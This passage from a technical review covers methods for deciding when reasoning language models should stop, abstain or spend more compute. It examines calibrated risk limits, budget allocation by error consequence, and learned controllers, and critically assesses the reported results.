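Abstaining on the second problem has a loss of 0 if the model's answer would have stayed wrong to the end. If the answer would have been right only at the ninth and tenth chunks, the loss is 0.33, because those are two of the six chunks from the fifth to the tenth.

Two further losses measure wasted effort. For a system that answers, the waste is the share of the budget it used after the first correct answer, at chunk $t'$. For a system that abstains, it is the share of the budget it spent on wrong answers:

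$$J^+=\frac{\max(0,\,t-t')}{T},\qquad J^-=\frac1T\sum_{k\le t}\mathbf 1[f_k\ne y^*].$$

These are 0.2 and 0.5 in the example. With an upper threshold of 0.60, the system would still have answered the first problem correctly, at chunk 4 and with no waste. With a threshold of 0.45, it would have answered incorrectly at chunk 3.

Both error losses can understate how often the system fails. As written, $\ell^+$ ignores wrong answers that the system gives when its budget runs out. Suppose that out of 100 problems the system stops confidently on 30, with 3 mistakes, and answers the other 70 at the end of the budget, with 35 mistakes. The average of $\ell^+$ is then 3%, though 38% of the answers are wrong. To limit all wrong answers, an operator would also have to make the system abstain when the budget runs out. The lower loss, $\ell^-$, gives little weight to problems that the model would have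 solved only at the very end, so a 10% limit on it may allow the system to abandon far more than 10% of the problems it could have solved.

### Choosing the thresholds

The system computes these losses on a calibration set, where it lets every problem run to the end of the budget. For each pair of a score and a threshold on a grid, it averages the error loss, adds the margin from Hoeffding's bound (the simplest of the upper confidence bounds) and keeps the pair if the total is within the operator's limit. It then picks the remaining pair that wastes the least computation. To use both thresholds, the operator sets two limits. The system finds the upper threshold first, then holds it fixed while fitting the lower curve.

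With 50 calibration problems and 90% confidence, the margin is 15.2 percentage points, so the method cannot certify a limit below 15.2%, even if there are no mistakes on those problems. For the upper threshold, the exact binomial bound would certify a limit of 4.5% in the same case.

The margin also covers only one pairing of score and threshold, fixed in advance. Four scores with 100 thresholds each give 400 pairings. Dividing the permitted error probability among them would restore the proof but increase the margin to 28.8 points. Wang and colleagues describe this correction but use the simpler margin in their experiments, so only test results support their limits there.

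### How well the limits held

The main test used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Wang and colleagues drew 50 problems at random for calibration, tested the resulting thresholds on other problems, and repeated this for 40 random splits. Without the margin, the average test error was within the limit, but many individual splits exceeded it, especially for the lower threshold. With the margin, the error stayed below the limit in every split. A margin this wide should produce this result, but it also makes the system stop later than it needs to. In another test on 800 problems from DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems, the margin made more difference as they shrank the calibration set from 40 problems to 16 and then 8.

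The efficiency tests also covered Qwen3-30B-A3B, the image-reading Qwen3-VL-8B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Besides AIME, the problems came from DeepScaleR (1,189), the graduate-level science set GPQA-Diamond (198) and the visual mathematics set MathVision (304). Letting calibration choose the score for each limit was generally as efficient as using the best single score. On Qwen3-8B it kept choosing the probe, but that result probably overstates the method's performance, because the probe was trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and the test problems ran from 1983 to 2025.

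To see what the lower threshold adds, Wang and colleagues pooled AIME and GPQA problems, labelled each by whether Qwen3-8B could solve it with the full budget, and built test sets with set proportions:

- With three solvable problems for each unsolvable one, the upper threshold achieved most of the savings and the lower one added little.
- At one to one and one to three, the upper threshold alone saved few tokens, because the model never became confident on many problems and ran to the end of its budget. Adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy for clearly fewer tokens.

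Reasoning mostly stopped at the upper threshold on solvable problems and at the lower threshold on unsolvable ones. Every abstention counted as a wrong answer, so abstaining could not raise the reported accuracy. *Compute When Worth It*, the 2025 version of the same work, reported that the two thresholds reduced reasoning computation by up to 52% on AIME, with accuracy close to that of full reasoning.

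### Where the guarantee can fail

Wang and colleagues assume that risk only rises or only falls as a threshold changes, so a stricter upper threshold never leads to more wrong answers. This assumption fails when a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. They acknowledge that only a large sample could confirm the assumption, and with a large sample the margin hardly matters. Dividing the error probability among all candidate thresholds would make the assumption unnecessary, because each threshold would then have its own valid bound.

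Another problem is that choosing the thresholds in two steps can break the guarantee on selective error. Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee holds only if the lower threshold removes at least as large a fraction of the wrong answers as of the right ones. Suppose the upper threshold alone gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a selective error of 10%. If the lower threshold then withholds 9 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, selective error falls to 5.8%. If it withholds 45 right and only 1 wrong, selective error rises to 16.7%. The share of all problems that get a confident wrong answer cannot rise, because the lower threshold never adds an answer. Searching over both thresholds jointly would fix the selective error problem, but it makes calibration much slower.

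The lower threshold is also sensitive to problem length. In the table above, a problem needs a confidence of 0.51 by the sixth chunk. That may suit problems that take ten chunks, but the system would abandon a twenty-chunk problem that was progressing well and had reached only 0.40 by then. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on short problems and tested on long ones, the lower threshold's errors exceeded the limit. The upper threshold was much less affected, except when the score was a token count. Thresholds with the margin also stayed within their limits when calibration used AIME and testing used GPQA, or the reverse. No theorem covers that case, and the margin may have been wide enough to absorb the difference.

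### Matching the answer that full reasoning would give

Conformal Thinking needs calibration problems with known answers. An earlier method, *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by stopping when the answer is stable. At each step, a probe predicts whether the current answer matches the one the model would give after using its full budget. Learn then Test sets the threshold for stopping. Strictly, this limits the probe's error in predicting the match. When the probe is confident, that error is close to the rate at which the two answers differ.

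One test problem is to find the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. A 70-billion-parameter model first reached the correct answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, with a probe score of 0.72. It then generated doubts about the answer, and the score fell to 0.65 and then 0.48. At step 41 it returned to 63, and the score rose to 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would stop there and skip the last seven steps.

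Stability is a useful criterion for problems that the model will never solve, because stopping early on them loses no correct answers. On GPQA, the method cut reasoning most on long attempts that were going to fail anyway. But the system then submits the wrong answer, because it cannot tell a stable wrong answer from a stable right one. If full reasoning gets 60% of problems right and the early answer differs on at most 10% of problems, accuracy could fall to 50%, but no lower.

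Wu and colleagues trained and calibrated their probes on 950 difficult mathematics and science problems. On 50 more problems from the same collection, the method saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks it saved at most 20%, and on one of them, MATH-500, it did no better than cutting off the reasoning at the same length for every problem.

*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, updates the probe during each problem. Each time the system continues reasoning, it adjusts the probe to score the step it just took closer to zero. Later steps that resemble earlier ones therefore tend to score lower, which makes a real change in the reasoning stand out. With a 10% error limit, this saved up to 47.5% of the computation on familiar kinds of problem. On MATH-500, which was new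 to the probe, it saved 67.0%, compared with 24.8% for a fixed probe. The error rate on MATH-500 stayed low, but the proof that errors stay under the limit assumes exchangeable problems, so it covers only the familiar kinds.

A system can also skip reasoning on some questions. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) has a model answer first without reasoning, and calls a thinking model only if that answer looks too uncertain. It counts a loss when the system gets a question wrong that the thinking model would have got right. It sets the uncertainty threshold using an upper confidence bound on this loss. The guarantee that the loss stays under the set limit holds if the bound at each candidate threshold is valid for future questions. The default bound uses a normal approximation, so the guarantee is approximate for small samples.

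With two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models and the fast model's token probabilities as the score, the results over 100 runs were:

| | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the loss | 3% | 8% |
| Average loss | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Average loss without the safety margin | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Questions sent to the thinking model | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Tokens saved | 37.6% | 23.1% |

Savings varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on MATH-500. Trying to skip thinking can also use more tokens than it saves, because the system generates a fast answer even when it goes on to call the thinking model. On ZebraLogic, a hand-picked threshold sent 77% of the puzzles to the thinking model and used 35% more tokens than thinking every time. When the test set included harder AIME problems, the average loss stayed within the limit. The system called the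 thinking model more often and saved less, which is the safer response to unfamiliar problems.

Checking that an answer is stable or agrees with a thinking model's answer does not guard against that model's own mistakes. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, a 3% limit on the extra loss still allows 23% wrong answers. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defends limiting only the extra loss by arguing that making the thinking model more accurate is a separate job from making it more efficient. That argument is reasonable for a firm that already trusts the full model. To limit wrong answers themselves, Chen and Li filter finished answers, but this saves no reasoning on the answers it rejects.

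*CATS* directly limits wrong answers while saving computation on models that offer a few levels of reasoning effort, such as low and high. It estimates the chance of success at each level, gives easier questions less effort, and uses conformal risk control to keep the probability of a wrong answer below the operator's limit. Choosing among effort levels cannot make a model more reliable than its best level allows, so the system can meet a strict limit only if it may also decline to answer.

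### Limits without labelled examples

Calibration is a burden when the questions keep changing. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) tested Conformal Thinking using that method's own protocol of 40 splits and 50 calibration problems. They calibrated it for Qwen3-8B on AIME, then used the thresholds with other models and mathematics sets. For strict error limits, calibration often produced no acceptable threshold, as one would expect from the 15-point margin. For looser limits, the transferred thresholds were too cautious and wasted tokens.

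Their alternative keeps two running totals for each problem, both starting at 1. One grows when the confidence score is above its recent average, and the other grows when the score falls. The system answers if the first total reaches $1/\alpha$ (10 when $\alpha=0.1$) and abstains if the second does. If a total has no underlying tendency to grow, its chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the system checks it.

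This is a proved limit on false alarms about the score's movement, but not on wrong answers, because the score also rises when a model settles steadily on a mistake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a further calibration step for anyone with a strict error target. The method does save computation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, with at most half of the full token use, it got 57.4% of problems right when it could both answer early and abstain early, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking. When neither method could abstain early, the difference was smaller, at 56.7% to 54.5%. The result also depended on the score used, which here measured how long the model had kept the same answer. When the score was based on token probabilities instead, Conformal Thinking did better at the smaller budgets.

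*CURVE* also works without labels, in systems that generate several candidate answers and check them with several verifiers. It adjusts the threshold for accepting an answer as questions arrive, using risk estimates based on the verifiers' outputs, and gives more weight to verifiers that agree with the others. It balanced compute and accuracy better than fixed budgets did. However, its risk estimate is a proxy, and if the verifiers make the same mistake, their agreement makes a wrong answer look safe. By contrast, *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi, 2026) proves limits on how often a system that changes which verifiers it uses will accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

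The main designs compare as follows:

| Source | What the system decides | What the limit applies to | Status of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Answer, abstain or keep reasoning | Confident wrong answers, and right answers lost by giving up | Proved for a threshold fixed in advance |
| Wu and colleagues | Stop or keep reasoning | Disagreement with the full-budget answer, as predicted by a probe | Proved, but a proxy for wrong answers |
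| *PAC Reasoning* | Whether to reason at all | Loss compared with the thinking model | Proved if the confidence bounds are valid |
| *CATS* | Which effort level to use | Wrong answers | Proved |
| Lee and colleagues | Answer, abstain or keep reasoning | False alarms about the score's movement | Proved, but a proxy for wrong answers |
| *CURVE* | Accept an answer or keep checking | Risk estimated from the verifiers | Proxy |

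### Is a fixed cut-off good enough?

For most of these methods, the reported savings are relative to full reasoning. Dong and colleagues asked whether such methods also beat the obvious alternative of stopping every question after the same number of tokens. They trained a small classifier to decide when stopping is safe, based on features such as the model's confidence, how long its answer has stayed the same, and how often words like "wait" appear. They used Learn then Test to hold both the classifier and the fixed cut-off to the same limit. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of all questions could be "lost", meaning that full reasoning would have answered them correctly but the shortened reasoning did not.

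| Task and model | Tokens saved by a fixed cut-off | Tokens saved by the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 21.2% | 14.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions across subjects, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5% | 22.7% |

On average, the learned rule is only slightly better than a fixed cut-off, and in 8 of the 15 combinations, which one was better changed as the error limit rose from 5% to 20%. The learned rule repeatedly interrupts the model for provisional answers, and some services charge for all the text so far each time. Depending on the price, always using the learned rule could save up to 27.4 percentage points less than using a fixed cut-off. Dong and colleagues therefore calibrate both and use whichever is cheaper.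 They did not let the system abstain early, so their comparison leaves out the savings that Wang and colleagues found on unsolvable problems.

They also applied rules calibrated on one benchmark to another without recalibrating. In 18 of 44 cases, the system lost more than the permitted 5% of questions. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the loss back under the limit every time. Recalibrating for a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 59 labelled questions from the new workload, and with only 59 the system can't lose any.

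## How should a limited budget be divided among tasks and reasoning steps?

The stopping rules so far treat each question separately. But most operators have one budget for many tasks, so tokens used on one task can't be used on the others. The same problem arises within a single hard task when a system has several partial solutions and only enough compute to develop some of them.

Extra computation helps only if it raises the chance of success, and success matters more when failure would do more harm. Many systems instead give more computation to harder tasks.

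### Consequence times gain

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, turn this into a simple rule. Suppose a system can attempt each task at a cheap tier or a premium tier, which could mean a stronger model or more attempts. Failing task $i$ has a loss of $w_i$, its consequence weight. The chance of success is $p_i$ at the cheap tier and $p_i+\Delta_i$ at the premium tier. If every task stays at the cheap tier, the expected loss is

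$$\sum_i w_i(1-p_i),$$

and upgrading task $i$ lowers it by $w_i\Delta_i$, which is the value of the extra computation before subtracting its cost. If all upgrades cost the same, the budget fixes how many the system can afford. Replacing an upgraded task with one that has a larger product always lowers the loss, so the system should upgrade the tasks with the largest products.

Here are four invented coding tasks:

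| Task | Weight | Success, cheap tier | Success, premium tier | Gain | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo in a help page | 1 | 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fix a crash on empty files | 3 | 40% | 80% | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Move customer records to a new database | 10 | 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Fix a file-deletion bug that nobody can reproduce | 10 | 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If the budget covers two upgrades, four plausible rules give four different answers:

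| Rule | Tasks upgraded | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight × gain | Database, crash | 3.2 |
| Largest weight | Database, deletion bug | 2.1 |
| Largest gain | Crash, typo | 1.55 |
| Hardest at the cheap tier | Deletion bug, crash | 1.3 |

The deletion bug is the hardest task, and no task is more serious, but it is the worst use of an upgrade. The system would do better to abstain on it or escalate it to a person, but the scheduler in He et al. has neither option.

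If upgrades use different amounts of the budget, the system can rank tasks by weight × gain divided by the amount used. This is optimal when the chosen upgrades use up the budget exactly. Otherwise, a different combination may fit the budget better.

### A test on software bugs

He and colleagues tested these rules on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. They used the published results of 16 coding systems, taking the four weakest as the cheap tier and the four strongest as the premium tier. Each rule could upgrade 75 of the 300 tasks to the premium tier.

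The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labelled the consequence of failing each task after reading the issue, the correct fix and the changed files. Low consequence (weight 0) meant cosmetic or documentation errors, medium (1) meant contained failures such as a crash in a rare case, and high (2), given to 44 tasks, meant harms such as silent data corruption or a security bypass. On 75 of the tasks, the labels agreed moderately with the majority view of three people. Maintainers had also copied fixes to older versions of the software more often for tasks with higher labels (8.3% of low, 20.6% of medium and 41.9% of high), which is some evidence for the labels, although the pattern was weaker within individual projects.

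A deployed system won't have the correct fix, so the researchers also had the same model predict the label from the issue alone. The model identified 39 of the 44 high-consequence tasks and labelled none of them as low, but it also labelled 45 medium tasks as high.

| Rule for the 75 upgrades | Weighted loss | Success on high-consequence tasks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest, judged from the systems' results | 268.25 | 6.8% | 5.4% |
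| Random | 231.20 | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Hardest, predicted from the issue | 224.00 | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Highest consequence, predicted from the issue | 209.75 | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| Highest consequence, using the reference labels | 205.75 | 58.5% | 18.7% |
| Predicted consequence × actual gain | 186.00 | 50.6% | 27.4% |

Upgrading the tasks with the highest predicted consequence solved about 14 more high-consequence tasks and 13 fewer of the others than upgrading tasks at random. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, but weighted loss fell by 9%. The 21.8% reduction that He and colleagues emphasise is relative to upgrading the tasks that turned out to be hardest. None of the 16 systems had solved any of the 76 hardest tasks, so that rule spent all 75 upgrades on tasks where an upgrade could not help.

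The correlation between difficulty and gain was −0.78, and still −0.49 without those 76 tasks. Part of this correlation results from how the two were measured. Difficulty was the share of the 16 systems that failed a task, and gain was calculated from eight of the same systems. Since the cheap tier solved only about 5% of tasks, a task that most systems failed was almost certain to show a small gain. When language models estimated difficulty from the issue alone, their estimates barely correlated with gain, so predicted difficulty is a poor guide to where computation will help.

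The predictor's accuracy may also be somewhat inflated, because the same model produced the reference labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the predictions instead, it identified only 23 of the 44 high-consequence tasks, and the success rate on those tasks was 36.9%.

### Why the practical rule leaves out the gain

The last rule in the table requires an estimate of how much each upgrade will help, and He and colleagues found no way to predict this before starting work. They asked two language models to forecast the success of a basic and an advanced agent on each task. The forecasts were somewhat informative about success, but the difference between the two agents' forecasts was almost uncorrelated with the true gain (correlations of −0.07 to 0.05). A statistical model trained on the text of the issues did little better. Their deployable rule therefore ranks tasks by predicted consequence alone.

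Leaving out the gain lowered overall accuracy from 27.4% to 18.4% but barely changed accuracy on high-consequence tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because the rule that included the gain used the same results to choose its upgrades and to measure their success. When the researchers used half of each tier's systems to choose upgrades and the other half to measure success, that rule's advantage over the hindsight difficulty rule shrank from 33.8% to 27.2%, with consequence taken from the reference labels.

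In the main experiment, an upgrade meant both a better system and more computation, so He and colleagues repeated the experiment with one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that made either one attempt or eight. A single attempt solved 14.2% of tasks, and at least one of eight attempts solved 37.0%. With the same total number of attempts, ranking by predicted consequence gave a weighted loss of 83.0, compared with 91.9 for random choice and 77.0 when the ranking also used the actual gain. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt passes its tests, so they assume the system can recognise the successful attempt.

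Giving the same agent a larger budget of thinking tokens did not consistently improve its results. An operator who wants to apply the rule through a commercial model's effort settings, such as Anthropic's five levels, should therefore check that high effort improves results on consequential tasks before reserving it for them.

Models don't reliably reason longer on high-consequence tasks by themselves. On SWE-bench Lite, the length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning didn't correlate with consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned 20.5% longer on high-consequence tasks than on low-consequence ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned 31.4% longer, though the correlations were weak. Two other models often ran out of tokens, which left them little room to adjust how long they reasoned.

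Allocating computation by how serious an error would be also works poorly in some settings. On BIRD, a set of database questions, mistakes were about equally serious, which left little basis for ranking the questions this way. On the financial questions in FinQA, premium computation brought little benefit. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, harder questions gained more from extra computation, and ranking by difficulty worked better until the most serious errors were about 30 times as serious as the least.

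### One price for every question

If all mistakes matter equally, the aim is simply to get as many right answers as possible for the money. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this by putting a price on computation. For each question $x$, the system draws $b$ answers from a model and takes a majority vote, where $b$ can be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. At a price of $\lambda_c$ per answer, the best choice is

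$$b^{*}(x)=\arg\max_b\,\big[\mathrm{Acc}(x,b)-\lambda_c\,b\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(x,b)$ is the chance that the vote is right.

Suppose the chance of being right is 40% with one or two answers, 60% with four, 75% with eight and 80% with sixteen. If a correct result is worth 1 and each answer drawn subtracts 0.02, the net values of one, four, eight and sixteen answers are 0.38, 0.52, 0.59 and 0.48, so the system should draw eight. If each answer subtracts 0.05, it should draw four. If the model is right 95% of the time on its first answer, or never right, one answer is enough with either subtraction.

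Raising the penalty on compute never increases total compute use, so a simple search can find the penalty that fits a given budget. This does not always solve the original budget problem exactly, although Zhai and colleagues state that it does. For example, if a single question has options that use 1 and 3 units of compute and the budget is 2, no penalty makes the system use exactly 2 units. In practice, they handle such gaps by randomly mixing the allocations from two nearby penalties. The difference is small when there are many questions.

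The method can also account for consequences by multiplying $\mathrm{Acc}(x,b)$ by the question's weight. He and colleagues' rule is then a special case, in which the system upgrades a task if weight × gain exceeds the price of the upgrade.

The best number of answers is known only after sampling many of them, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict it. They drew 48 answers to each of 200 questions from MATH, worked out the best allocation, and trained the classifier on 16 simple features, such as the question's length, whether it contains fractions, and an uncertainty estimate from one cheap model call. These were the results for DeepSeek-V3 with a budget of three answers per question:

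| Method | Average answers drawn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same number for every question | 2.00 | 51.7% |
| More for longer questions | 3.02 | 52.9% |
| Random allocation | 2.98 | 53.4% |
| Learned classifier | 2.73 | 57.5% |
| Best allocation in hindsight | 3.02 | 58.6% |

The 5.8-point gain over the uniform method overstates the improvement. Three was not an allowed number of answers, so the uniform method drew only two, and voting between two answers is no better than drawing one because the system must pick arbitrarily when they disagree. The gain over random allocation, a fairer comparison, is 4.1 points.

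The classifier's reported accuracy may also be too high. The classifier matched the best allocation on 91% to 99% of questions in the main experiments, but on only 82% in a separate test that pooled data from three models. The main results varied by only about 0.1 points between random splits of the data, which is implausibly little for test sets of 40 questions. Those results probably include questions that the classifier saw in training.

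Even with a budget of three answers per question, the best allocation in hindsight gave only one answer to 63% to 69% of MATH questions. Generating sixteen answers instead of one raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on questions of medium difficulty, 5 to 7 on easier ones and 3 to 4 on harder ones. In contrast, He et al. found more benefit on the harder MATH questions, so the kind of question that benefits most seems to depend on the model and the form of extra computation.

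### One token budget for a whole exam

Zhai and colleagues choose each allocation separately and meet the budget only on average. A strict limit is harder to manage, because a model that uses too many tokens on the first problem may not reach the last. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a model three mathematics problems at once and a fixed number of tokens for all of them. The model must answer them in order, and its output is cut off when the tokens run out.

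Dividing a token budget among problems can be treated as a version of the knapsack problem, which asks how to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. The bag is the token budget, and the items are the possible levels of effort on each problem, with at most one level chosen per problem. But in this version, the model has to choose a level before it's clear how many tokens the attempt will take or whether it will succeed, and it can't return to an earlier problem.

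Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to start each problem by either predicting whether its solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or skipping the problem. The training examples are the model's own correct solutions, labelled by their actual length, and problems it failed on every attempt, labelled "skip". In the second stage, the model practises on whole exams, with 1,024 tokens for each exam. It earns a point for a problem only if both its answer and its length prediction are correct. A wrong answer loses no points, so the only reason to skip a problem is to save tokens for the others.

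Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way and tested it on 5,000 sets of three problems, with the problems in either a mixed order or an order that put harder ones earlier. The average scores out of 3 were:

| Model and training | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Harder ones earlier, 1,024 tokens | Harder ones earlier, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no extra training | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
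| First stage without length predictions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Both stages without length predictions | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| First stage with length predictions | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Full method | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no extra training | 1.41 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.32 |

The small trained model did better than GPT-4o-mini when tokens were very scarce. It had learned to leave tokens for later problems, whereas the untrained model used most of them on the earlier ones. With 512 tokens, putting harder problems earlier instead of ordering them from easy to hard reduced the untrained model's score by 73% and the trained model's by 14%.

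However, much of the improvement has little to do with dividing the budget. Training on correct solutions without length predictions raised the score in the last column from 0.15 to 0.76. With 4,096 tokens, which should be plenty for three problems, the full method still scored 38% of the available points and the untrained model 23%. The training therefore also seems to have made the model better at producing correct answers in the required form. Length predictions helped most at 512 tokens, a tighter limit than the model had seen in training. At 1,024 tokens, the model did slightly better without them.

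The predictions matched the actual length 87% to 92% of the time. This may not show much foresight, since a model that predicts a short solution can then write a short one to match.

### Dividing computation among partial solutions

The gain from extra computation is easier to judge after work has started. In He and colleagues' repeated-attempts experiment, a verifier graded failed first attempts without seeing the correct fix. Its score gave some indication of whether any of seven further attempts would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.65. A controller can use such evidence during a task.

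Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoT²-Meta*, describe a controller that manages a tree of partial solutions and needs no training. A language model extends a partial solution by continuing directly, breaking the problem into parts, or checking the work so far. The same model, using a different prompt, then scores every step from 0 to 1 on three criteria. Relevance to the problem counts for 20% of the step's score, logical soundness for 50%, and evidence of correcting an earlier mistake for 30%. The value of a branch is

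$$v=0.6\,v_{\text{steps}}+0.4\,v_{\text{answer}},$$

where $v_{\text{steps}}$ is the average step score and $v_{\text{answer}}$ is the model's stated confidence in the whole solution.

Fixed thresholds determine most of the controller's actions:

- It prunes a branch, abandoning it for good, if the value is below 0.35.
- It repairs a promising branch with a weak step by keeping everything before the first step that scores below 0.5 and regenerating the rest.
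- It stops and answers if a branch reaches 0.90.
- In one version, it abstains if the best branch ends below a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8, and a fallback method then draws 16 new answers and takes a vote.

Otherwise it expands the branch with the highest value of

$$v+1.25\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n+1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of selections so far and $n$ is the number of times it has visited this branch. The second term favours neglected branches. After nine selections, a branch with a value of 0.7 and four visits scores 1.55, while one with a value of 0.5 and a single visit scores 1.84. The controller would therefore expand the weaker branch, in case its low value is misleading.

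Ma and colleagues tested the method on 15 benchmarks with Claude 4.5, allowing 16 model calls per question, including the calls that score steps. Average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 76.3% for the best competing tree search, 71.6% for a choice among 16 complete answers and 67.4% for a single answer. Removing parts of the controller lowered accuracy:

| Version | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on graduate-level science | Tokens per question |
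|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 92.8% | 90.4% | 5,280 |
| Step scores only | 89.5% | 86.2% | 5,840 |
| Repair every branch | 88.5% | 85.3% | 8,920 |
| No pruning | 88.2% | 84.1% | 9,850 |
| Answer confidence only | 87.8% | 84.5% | 6,430 |
| No step scoring | 86.5% | 82.3% | 6,120 |

Pruning nearly halved the number of tokens and raised accuracy, because the controller could use its remaining calls on better branches. Ma and colleagues also report a version without the tree, but its results are identical to those of a single answer, so that comparison removes the whole controller and doesn't isolate the tree's benefit.

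The controller rarely stopped early, using 15.2 of its 16 calls on average, perhaps because of the scoring formula. A solution without mistakes has nothing to correct, so a strict scorer would give each step at most 0.7. This would limit the branch's value to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82, which is below the threshold for stopping.

Some of the reported numbers also conflict. Accuracy on MATH is 92.8% with 16 calls in one place and 85.3% with 64 calls in another. Accuracy on the science questions when choosing among 16 answers is reported as both 79.6% and 84.2%. That 4.6-point difference is nearly as large as the method's 5.2-point lead over the best competing search on the same benchmark. The ablations are more useful for comparing parts of the design than for estimating how well the whole system would perform elsewhere.

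Other designs use different signals to divide the budget. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026), a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps, directs computation towards the better lines of reasoning. This produced large gains on MATH-500 and several-fold improvements on harder competition problems. *Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) divides a user-set budget among search, further samples and verification, based on calibrated uncertainty and how much each is estimated to improve reliability. In tests with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, multi-step factual questions and programming, it matched the reliability of fixed strategies with a smaller budget.

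*Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets the effort for each round of reasoning by estimating how much work remains. A language model first rates the task from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and finding relevant information, and the system tracks the four highest. After each round, it estimates how much of each demand is still unmet, lists missing facts and results that need checking, and sets the effort level for the next round. It stops when it judges the task solved. Across three models and six benchmarks, accuracy was 21.9% higher than with direct prompting and 9% higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the repeated assessments also use computation, and the benefit of tracking unmet demands varied between models.

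### Steering a single line of reasoning

Wen and colleagues built MetaCtrl, a small trained controller that follows one line of reasoning instead of a tree. It either lets the reasoner continue or adds a short instruction to be more concise, skip ahead or conclude. It never supplies any part of the solution and doesn't need access to the reasoner's token probabilities or activations.

It learns from the results of complete attempts. For each training problem, the system makes several attempts and gives each a reward of

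$$R=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,e & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $e$ runs from 0 for the longest correct attempt to 1 for the shortest. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and a fourth attempt is wrong, the rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1. Training makes the controller's choices in above-average attempts more likely. An incorrect attempt gains nothing from being short, so the controller has no incentive to save tokens by giving up.

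Before training, the controller prompted the reasoner to be concise 86.9% of the time on the hardest MATH-500 problems and almost never let it continue undisturbed. After training, it let the reasoner continue 77.2% of the time on those problems and 65.8% of the time on the easiest. It prompted the reasoner to conclude 5.0% of the time on the hardest problems and 15.0% of the time on the easiest. On medium- and high-difficulty problems, training the controller raised accuracy by 12.5 to 15.2 points and shortened the text by 40% to 49%.

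Much larger models without this training did worse in the same role. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 58.0% with no controller and 62.8% with MetaCtrl. It was 55.2% when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, chose the actions, and 47.2% with GPT-5.6-Luna, which often cut the reasoning short on difficult problems. Being able to solve problems evidently doesn't ensure that a model can judge how much reasoning another model needs.

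The size of the rewards also matters. Doubling the bonus for short solutions shortened the text further, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 82.0%, below the reasoner's 85.2% without a controller. Halving the penalty for a wrong answer had a similar but smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 85.8%. Doubling the reward for a right answer raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 90.8% with less shortening, but reduced it from 42.4% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions. Of the five settings that Wen and colleagues tried, only the one they adopted beat the uncontrolled reasoner on all five benchmarks. If they chose it using those same benchmarks, the main results somewhat overstate the controller's benefit.

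The reported savings cover only the reasoner's tokens, not the computation the controller uses each time it reads the reasoner's working. Wen and colleagues still measured a substantial reduction in total response time when both setups had the same amount of GPU memory.

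## Do language models become more cautious when told that mistakes cost more?

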